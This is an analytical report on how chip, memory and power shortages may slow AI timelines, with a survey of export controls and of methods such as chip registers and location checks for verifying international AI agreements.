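The figure to watch for power is the time between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI assumed a delay of one or two quarters when it estimated how many chips were running at the end of 2025. A measured delay of three or more quarters would suggest that buildings and electricity had become a tighter limit than chips, even if SK Hynix and TSMC were still sold out.

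## What supply limits do to AI timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and most timelines assume that computing power keeps growing at about its recent rate. How much a shortage delays progress depends on whether it reduces supply once or slows its growth. Suppose developers get half the chips they wanted one year, and supply then grows as before. The computing power used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the developers fall ln(2)/ln(5) years behind, or about five months, and the delay stays that long. If growth instead slows so that an increase that used to take two years takes four, they are two years behind after four years and five years behind after ten.

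### Bigger steps take longer to build

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that labs' computing power would soon grow more slowly. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment would earn, so investors prefer to expand about tenfold and check the revenue before deciding whether to continue. But each expansion takes longer to build than the one before.

| Lab's investment in computing | What the lab has to arrange | Lead time |
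| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

That comes to roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase. OpenAI's computing was worth over $15 billion at the time and growing 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for lead times, Edelman and Ho expected 2035. The delay is five years for fewer than two tenfold increases because the waits add up. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold. If each step starts only when the last one has finished, and takes four months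 longer than the one before, the steps take about ten years instead of 5.3. Edelman and Ho also say that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase, which would give 2032 by the same calculation.

The slowdown hasn't shown up yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year in November 2026 and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Higher chip rents account for some of this year's growth, but probably not most of it.

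The premise that everyone waits for results before taking the next step is weak. Builders overlap the phases of construction and can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Labs also rent capacity that cloud companies started building earlier. The premise fits suppliers better than labs, as the memory makers' late start on new factories showed.

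### When the labs run out of other people's chips

A lab can grow faster than the chip factories only while other users are giving up their share. When Josh You of Epoch AI imagined two labs starting with 20% of the world's compute, he had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, which together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they grow a third faster than the world, their share after *t* years is

20% × (4/3)^*t*.

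The labs' share of the world's computing reaches 40% after 2.4 years, in mid-2028, and 80% after 4.8 years, in late 2030. These dates depend heavily on how fast the world's computing grows. If it grew only 2.6-fold a year, the labs would reach 80% in early 2029. Competition from other developers would also make the limit arrive sooner. You thinks that the five best-supplied labs, including those at Google, Meta and xAI, had somewhat under half of the total. If they had 40% and each grew its computing a third faster than the world, together they would have all of it by early 2029.

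After that, the labs can grow only as fast as world production. You calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year. Since chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, spending would have to roughly triple (4 ÷ 1.3). Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, around 9% of the world's current annual output. Nobody will spend that much unless AI is already speeding up the economy a great deal.

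If spending instead grew 14% a year, as SemiAnalysis now forecasts for 2027 to 2030, each year's new chips would provide about 1.5 times as much computing as the previous year's. You doesn't expect progress to stop. Training runs could also keep growing fivefold a year for a year or two after growth in overall compute slows, because labs can give them a larger share of the chips. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024. But if a lab's compute triples each year while its largest run grows fivefold, that share rises to about 28% in two years, leaving a smaller share for experiments.

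### From slower computing to slower progress

The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for the task, and METR (2026) warns against reading a time horizon as how long a model can work on its own.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates for years. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that better algorithms come only from running more experiments. In the long run this gives

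growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute,

where both growth rates are logarithmic, *γ* is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon, and *r* is the percentage by which 1% more experimental compute improves the algorithms. They use about 0.45 for *γ* and 0.95 for *r*, so horizons grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons.

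Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down around 2028, models that can do one-month tasks half the time are forecast to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that can do them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they otherwise would, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

A comparison of different-sized models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, tested the assumption about training compute. Horizons rose nearly in proportion to training compute across four orders of magnitude, though the gains tapered off a little at the top. If that tapering is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45%.

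Time horizons have since grown faster than the formula predicts. METR reported in November 2026 that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, compared with every seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used. Under their formula, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce this, several times faster than any lab's compute has grown. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the earlier part of this speed-up to reinforcement learning, which used only a fraction of total training compute, and concludes that progress depends less on compute than people had believed.

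The table shows how much this matters for a slowdown. It starts from the 27 hours that METR reported for the best public models on its new tasks, and the slowdown columns halve the growth rate from the start of 2029.

| Task length in working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | With slowdown | Doubling every 7 months | With slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
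| One year | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Ten years | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |

At the current pace, the slowdown comes too late to affect one-year tasks and delays ten-year tasks by about nine months. At the old pace, it delays one-year tasks by a year and a half and ten-year tasks by more than three years. Nobody can test a model on ten-year tasks, so the last row only shows how the delay grows for more distant milestones.

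Progress could return to its old pace. Reinforcement learning started from so little compute that labs could multiply it many times over without buying many more chips, but they can't do that indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this kind of reason, though it hadn't arrived by November. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that compute limits would slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because more spending on algorithms would make up part of the difference.

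Forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier while memory and logic chips were selling out. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the project's forecasters moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a shift from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting progress that is a decent amount faster. These forecasters are watching the same few models, so their judgements aren't independent of METR's measurements.

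### Whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips

Whitfill and colleagues' formula leaves out AI systems that do research. A lab that couldn't get more chips might run thousands of AI researchers on the ones it had, and they might find algorithms that made the next AI researchers better and let them run on less compute. If that loop were strong enough, software progress could keep accelerating without new hardware, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that machine learning research depends on experiments, which need chips.

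**Labour and compute are complements.** Economists describe the trade-off with a formula that gives the speed of progress relative to today's:

speed = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

*K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both relative to today. If *ρ* is below zero, progress requires both inputs, and even unlimited labour can't speed it up to more than 2^(−1/*ρ*) times its present rate unless compute also grows.

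| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*) | Fastest possible progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0 | 1 | No ceiling |

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Estimates of *ρ* from the rest of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and a well-known estimate for US manufacturing is −0.4.

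Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, directly estimated how easily AI labs can substitute compute for labour, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chips became far cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more computing per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are easy to swap. But frontier models also grew, so each experiment of frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. After allowing for this, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier experiments.

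Neither estimate should change anyone's view much. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second estimate is about, never changes in their data.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson finds it implausible that compute limits would cap AI progress below ten times today's speed. He doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Factory studies cover ratios of labour to capital that vary about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also count workers without allowing for smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that raising every colleague to the level of the best would speed up progress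 sixfold. Davidson thinks the substitution parameter *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute hardly limits progress until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. His estimate rests largely on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms let labs run more experiments with the same compute. If a lab needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of frontier models count. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips for a decade, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell, but algorithms kept improving.

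Some evidence supports the sceptics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In other words, some improvements help only in big models. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would not help until a lab had enough training compute to use it, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop making progress, however clever they were.

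**Ideas get harder to find.** Even without a ceiling, the loop accelerates only if *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when all research inputs double, is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the loop fizzles out. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from OpenAI's growth that *r* is about 0.95. They also estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If AI multiplies only the labour, the effective return is a third of 0.95, or about 0.3. Their other estimates, which use counts of published papers, are above 1 but fall below it when multiplied by a third.

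Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough when *ρ* is zero. The two positions differ mainly over whether better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If better algorithms increase the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers, the threefold cut largely disappears. Ho and Whitfill want someone to settle this by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing what they invent.

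*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that must all be done, some of which only humans can do. In this model, cheaper AI adds more of the labour that AI already supplies, while more capable AI reduces the number of tasks that only humans can do.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the current strength of the whole feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. They use Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made a lab's research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI over a period in which the index rose 16 points, which is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The staff's figure is probably too high, since people overrate how much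 AI helps them.

At 9%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original. The loop multiplies growth in chips and staff from outside it, so slower chip growth would still slow progress. But the 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and the figure has been rising. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

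Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. Such an explosion would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Overall, AI researchers would probably reduce the effect of a chip shortage in 2028 to 2030 but not eliminate it. That could change quickly if the productivity gain per point passes the threshold.

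### Shortages that hit training and shortages that hit inference

Memory, the most likely limit in 2027, mostly constrains inference, since ordinary pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic speed. A memory shortage should therefore delay the wide use of a new ability more than its first appearance in a lab.

Even that delay may be short. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company with half the chips it wants can serve the same users at the same level of ability about three months later than it could with all of them. The rate varies a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites falls of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold for token prices. Prices also fall when companies accept lower margins, which doesn't reduce the memory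 needed. And users tend to move on to newer models that generate more tokens per answer, so the shortage continues.

Labs can protect their research by serving fewer users. If a lab splits its compute evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, moving a quarter of the serving chips to research gives research 25% more compute. When compute triples every year, that equals less than three months of growth, and the lab loses revenue that would have paid for its next chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more compute. Through lost revenue, a shortage that starts with customers can reach training a year or two later.

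Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because reinforcement learning and AI systems that do research both rely heavily on inference. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. As labs hand more of their research to AI, a memory shortage therefore slows discovery more too. A lab that used AI labour to make up for scarce experiments would replace a need for arithmetic with a need for memory.

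### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives the longest delay in this literature and treats money as the final limit. GPT-4 trained in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times as much computing power, so computing power would have grown 3.55-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from higher spending. On that trend, the largest training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

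Nesov thinks the 2028 system is borderline plausible but the 2030 system isn't, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, training systems would grow only 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth expected from 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 years, until 2050. Nesov also expects natural text to run out around 2029, so the later growth would improve ability less than the same growth did before.

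Several commenters disputed the date. One estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3-fold a year and each chip's efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together. Nesov got nearly the same number by assuming budgets grow 10% a year, and accepted that the second 2,000-fold increase might come by 2045. Cutting out Nvidia's profit margin would save less than three years, and only once. By contrast, another commenter argued that chips might improve more slowly if the spending that pays for chip research stopped growing.

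The more serious objection is to the condition. Nesov assumed that a mildly useful product for everyone in the world can earn about $100 billion a year, and thought the winning AI companies might stay at that level for a while. Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI's was about $50 billion in November, so their combined revenue was already close to that level, years before the budgets are supposed to run out. Growth could still stall, as OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn.

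One commenter expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because labs take years to make full use of the chips they already have. By then, at METR's current pace, models would be doing tasks that take a person years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a more cautious estimate from the older trend, and expects the level that trend predicts for 2030 to arrive between 2030 and 2032. Nesov doesn't particularly expect the decades-long slowdown, which would require reinforcement learning to stop producing gains at scale and no other large advance to replace it. He wrote the post because he couldn't confidently rule that out.

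## Which inputs could be used to restrict or verify AI development

Input shortages slow AI development even when no one intends them to. The United States deliberately creates one for China, and some researchers want governments to be able to limit dangerous AI development by international agreement. Both approaches require an input that governments can withhold or count, and the scarcest input at a given time is often a poor choice.

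### Why scarcity is a poor guide

In late 2024, a government that chose chip packaging as the input to control because it was scarce would have lost much of its leverage before a treaty could be negotiated. Packaging was the obvious candidate then, because AI chip designers were using nearly all of the capacity, but within a year TSMC had expanded its lines and other companies were offering alternatives.

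EUV lithography machines aren't limiting AI scaling yet, but only one company sells them. Large electricity users are easy to observe, but electricity is hard to withhold because developers can get it in many ways.

Scarcity, control by a few suppliers and ease of observation are separate properties of an input. Withholding an input requires that a few suppliers control it, and checking an agreement requires that the input be easy to observe. Scarcity mainly affects how much a ban costs the seller. A memory maker that has sold out loses almost nothing by refusing a buyer. Sellers may still resist a ban because they care about future customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia lobbied in 2025 to keep an export bill out of the defence budget while its chips were selling out.

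*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that computing power suits regulation because regulators can measure it and detect large clusters, suppliers can deny users access to hardware, and a few companies dominate key steps of the supply chain. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold.

Concentration has held up best since then. Exclusion has weakened because Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they can't buy. Measurement has also become less simple, because arithmetic speed doesn't reflect the memory limits on generating long answers.

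The properties that make an input useful for restricting or verifying AI development last for different lengths of time. An input stops being scarce when new supply or a substitute arrives. Its suppliers lose control of it when somebody else learns to make it, which can take a decade or more. Inspectors can no longer detect the activity they are looking for once it becomes small enough to hide.

### Cutting off supply

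A ban on new EUV machines would work slowly, because chipmakers already have hundreds. If ASML stopped every delivery at the end of 2026, about 340 machines would remain. They could make about 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year if chipmakers used them for nothing else. With 1.8-fold annual growth, AI would need about two-thirds of them in 2028 and more than all of them in 2029. With 1.4-fold growth, it wouldn't need them all until 2031.

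Withholding maintenance would work sooner, because the machines need parts and specialist engineers. The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills before the US Congress, covers both. According to Faisal, it would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, so the Dutch government has an economic reason to resist.

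**Leading-edge logic.** TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If TSMC refused a customer, that customer's supply of advanced chips would run out within months. Samsung and Intel are the only close substitutes outside China, and both work closely with the United States.

Controls on chip production are weakest at identifying the end user. A chip factory receives designs and payments, but neither reliably shows who will use the chips. CSIS reports the allegation that Huawei used front companies to get its TSMC chips.

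**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** Only three companies outside China make HBM at scale, so the South Korean and US governments could cut off most of the world's access to it. The effect of a ban depends heavily on its timing. Chinese buyers had months of warning and built a stockpile that lasted into 2026. A ban that took effect the day it was announced would have prevented much of that stockpiling.

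A shortage of HBM also hurts inference more than ordinary pre-training. A government would therefore do better to withhold memory if it wanted to limit how many AI agents a rival can run, and processors if it wanted to stop one large training run.

**Packaging.** TSMC's rivals could replace some of its packaging within a year or two, far sooner than anyone could replace its logic factories.

A ban on selling finished accelerators immediately restricts anyone who buys openly, but smugglers can evade it because accelerators are small, valuable and easy to resell. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In March of that year, US prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according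 to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Renting chips abroad was probably a bigger gap than smuggling. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China.

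A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 16,000 points, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 30% of peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP, less than 3% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027.

The rule's weakness is that the US government has to know who the customer is. Nvidia can help, because it decides who gets scarce chips. It now reportedly asks cloud companies for their customer lists before it allocates any, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. That power depends on scarcity, because a cloud company that could quickly buy equivalent chips elsewhere would have less reason to hand over its customer list.

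The political will to restrict chip exports may not last as long as the technical lead. Newsday reported on Commerce Department rules that let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which earlier controls had blocked, to approved Chinese customers. Congress is now moving to tighten controls. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, a minimum shorter than the time it takes to build a chip factory. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

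### Whether controls speed up substitutes

Critics of export controls argue that they backfire by giving the target a reason to build its own industry. This can happen, so it matters how long a control helps before the target's extra effort cancels out the benefit.

Suppose a ban cuts a country's new computing power to a quarter of what it would have been, but the effort to replace imports raises the growth of its yearly supply from 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Yearly supply would catch up with the level expected without the ban after ln(4)/ln(2.5/1.8), or about 4.2 years, and total supply since the ban would catch up after about five and a half. These growth rates are invented, but they show that a control can restrict computing power for years even when critics are right that it speeds up domestic production.

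China's progress so far is consistent with a long catch-up. Huawei's output is growing quickly, but even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario it remains far below Nvidia's in 2030.

Export controls also probably didn't cause most of China's effort to build its own chip industry. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held up shipments and still promoted Chinese chips. This suggests that China wants its own industry for strategic reasons and would fund one even without a ban.

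The objection is strongest against restricting only finished chips, which is most likely to backfire because it gives Huawei a captive market. Banning lithography machines and HBM as well limits how many chips Huawei can make for that market. The bills before Congress at least combine a chip ban with limits on equipment.

### What an inspector has to prove

An agreement to limit AI development would give its members a different problem. Everyone could keep buying chips, but each would want proof that the others were using them as promised. The fullest treatment is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They split the problem into four claims that an inspector has to check:

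1. The declared training and inference really took place as declared.
2. The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. Nobody used declared data centres for undeclared work.
4. Nobody has large undeclared data centres or scattered collections of chips.

A competent cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the weakest check determines the overall chance of catching one. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, secret work in a known data centre 90% of the time and a hidden data centre 40% of the time. The cheat would use a hidden data centre, and the overall chance of detection would be 40%. Raising the detection rate for known data centres from 90% to 99% would not change that. Adding an independent method that finds half of all hidden data centres would raise it to 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5).

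Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

They limit the goal to "large-scale" computing, which means thousands of high-end chips running for months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. Smaller uses would be hard to distinguish from measurement error, and checking them would intrude on ordinary computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) has a narrower scope, covering unauthorised development and leaving deployment to future work.

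### Counting chips as they leave the factory

Baker and colleagues recommend counting AI chips instead of electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips are easiest to count at the factory, where a few companies handle nearly all the supply. Inspectors could also compare records from different points in the supply chain, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

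Suppose memory makers report producing 80 million HBM stacks in a year, and the accelerators on a register contain 79 million. The missing million would be enough for 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. But if 5% of packages fail and each failure wastes its memory, 4 million stacks would be missing without any diversion. Inspectors would have to count the scrap too, and a factory could hide a million stacks by overstating its failure rate by 1.25 percentage points.

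A developer evading limits on AI training wouldn't need many chips. Running at 30% of peak speed, about 43,000 GB200s could repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days. That is equivalent to about 107,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the computing power that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. If a register missed 1% of the world's chips, the missing chips could complete the same run in under seven weeks.

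Outside estimates are far less accurate than this. The gap between Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the computing power running at the end of 2025 is big enough for 37 such runs at once. A register would need company records and physical checks, and would have to include chips already sold.

### Checking where chips are

Once a chip is on a register, inspectors need to know whether it has moved. A common proposal is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options, rates this as the most promising approach. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a trusted server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The technique has worked in a demonstration on H100s.

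Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so a chip that answers a server within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of it. China is more than 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in China would need at least 15 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server. A late reply proves little, because the network may just be busy.

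AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide and that Nvidia could add location verification through a firmware update. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the median error at about 60 miles. The think tank CSET puts accuracy at 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either figure is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

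Proof of identity is the weaker part of the method. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) warns that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key. That person could then leave a device with the key in the approved country and move the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware instead, and recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A chip that is never online can't respond to checks, so the rules have to treat a missing response as suspicious.

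Governments already track some chip shipments. I-Connect007 reports that five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers hidden in Dell and Super Micro shipments, usually in the packaging. The trackers help catch smugglers, but they don't show where a chip goes after it is unpacked.

Location checks on chips are moving from proposals to practice. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can confirm the identity and location of chips for US audits. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. According to Voltgrid News, its signed proof of identity works only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, so older ones would need another method. Nvidia will also keep checking customer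 sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By July it was on course to be included in the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts (Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

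The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's own requirement a few weeks later supports his account.

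On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval the three bills needed, endorsed adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three was law as of 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of them pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). That estimate probably predates Scott's endorsement.

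The Chip Security Act would be a modest start for verification. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lists several options, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman has no legal training, but rightly argues that inspections should come at random times, because a predictable schedule would give cheaters time to move chips.

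The text also covers only chips that leave the United States. It could help to enforce export controls, but other countries would learn nothing from it about American data centres, which hold at least half of the world's AI computing power.

The bill also separates monitoring chips from disabling them. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying the Act should not be read as requiring a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which the system would check before a chip could connect. Chips that stop working without a licence would let governments deny computing power after the sale. But hackers could target the mechanism and governments could abuse it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

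### What satellites can see

Satellite images help find hidden data centres, the fourth of the inspector's claims. The 43,000 GB200s in the earlier example would draw about 126 megawatts, counting cooling and losses, which is less than the average site in Epoch AI's database. That database covers only about half of the world's AI computing. Intelligence agencies should do better because they have better images and more staff, but how much better is secret.

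Images are much better for finding an AI data centre than for measuring it. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, a site estimated at 1,000 megawatts could easily have 1,400, and that gap could hide the 90 megawatts of IT power needed for the example run. The error grows when the type of chip is unknown, as in Epoch AI's nearly fourfold range for Huawei's Horinger campus.

Cooling equipment gives off heat only when the machines are running, so Epoch AI could use infrared video from a drone to see which of Meta's tents were working. But heat can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six verification layers, and these error ranges support that ranking.

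Splitting a training run across sites makes it much harder to find. Over 20 sites, the example run needs about 2,150 chips and 6 megawatts at each, which is normal for a data centre. Training methods that rarely exchange data would also leave no unusual traffic between the sites. A register of chips would still work, since it would list the same 43,000 chips wherever they are.

### Meters, network taps and people

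Even when inspectors know that a data centre exists, they still have to find out what it is used for. Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this without trusting the owner's chips. Inspectors attach sensors, such as power meters, to the servers and use the readings to estimate the total computing done. They then rerun random samples of the declared work on a separate, secure cluster. If the samples match and the declared work adds up to the estimated total, the data centre can have done little secret work.

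The meters' margin of error determines how much computing a developer could hide. If the meters were accurate to 5%, a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could hide 85,000, enough to complete a training run like Grok 4's in under four months. Baker and colleagues list better models of how much power a given job should draw as an open research problem. Until researchers develop such models, meters would catch large violations in a small data centre more reliably than small violations in a large one.

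Inspectors could use network taps to intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work. A training run produces distinctive traffic, with large exchanges after each step. Inspectors could fit some versions of these taps to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware beside the chips.

Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view of how they are used, for instance by keeping signed logs of the programs that ran. These features require secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and a chip that at least shows signs of any tampering. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have announced or built versions of a related feature called Confidential Computing, which lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it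 with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues think determined attackers could break current versions.

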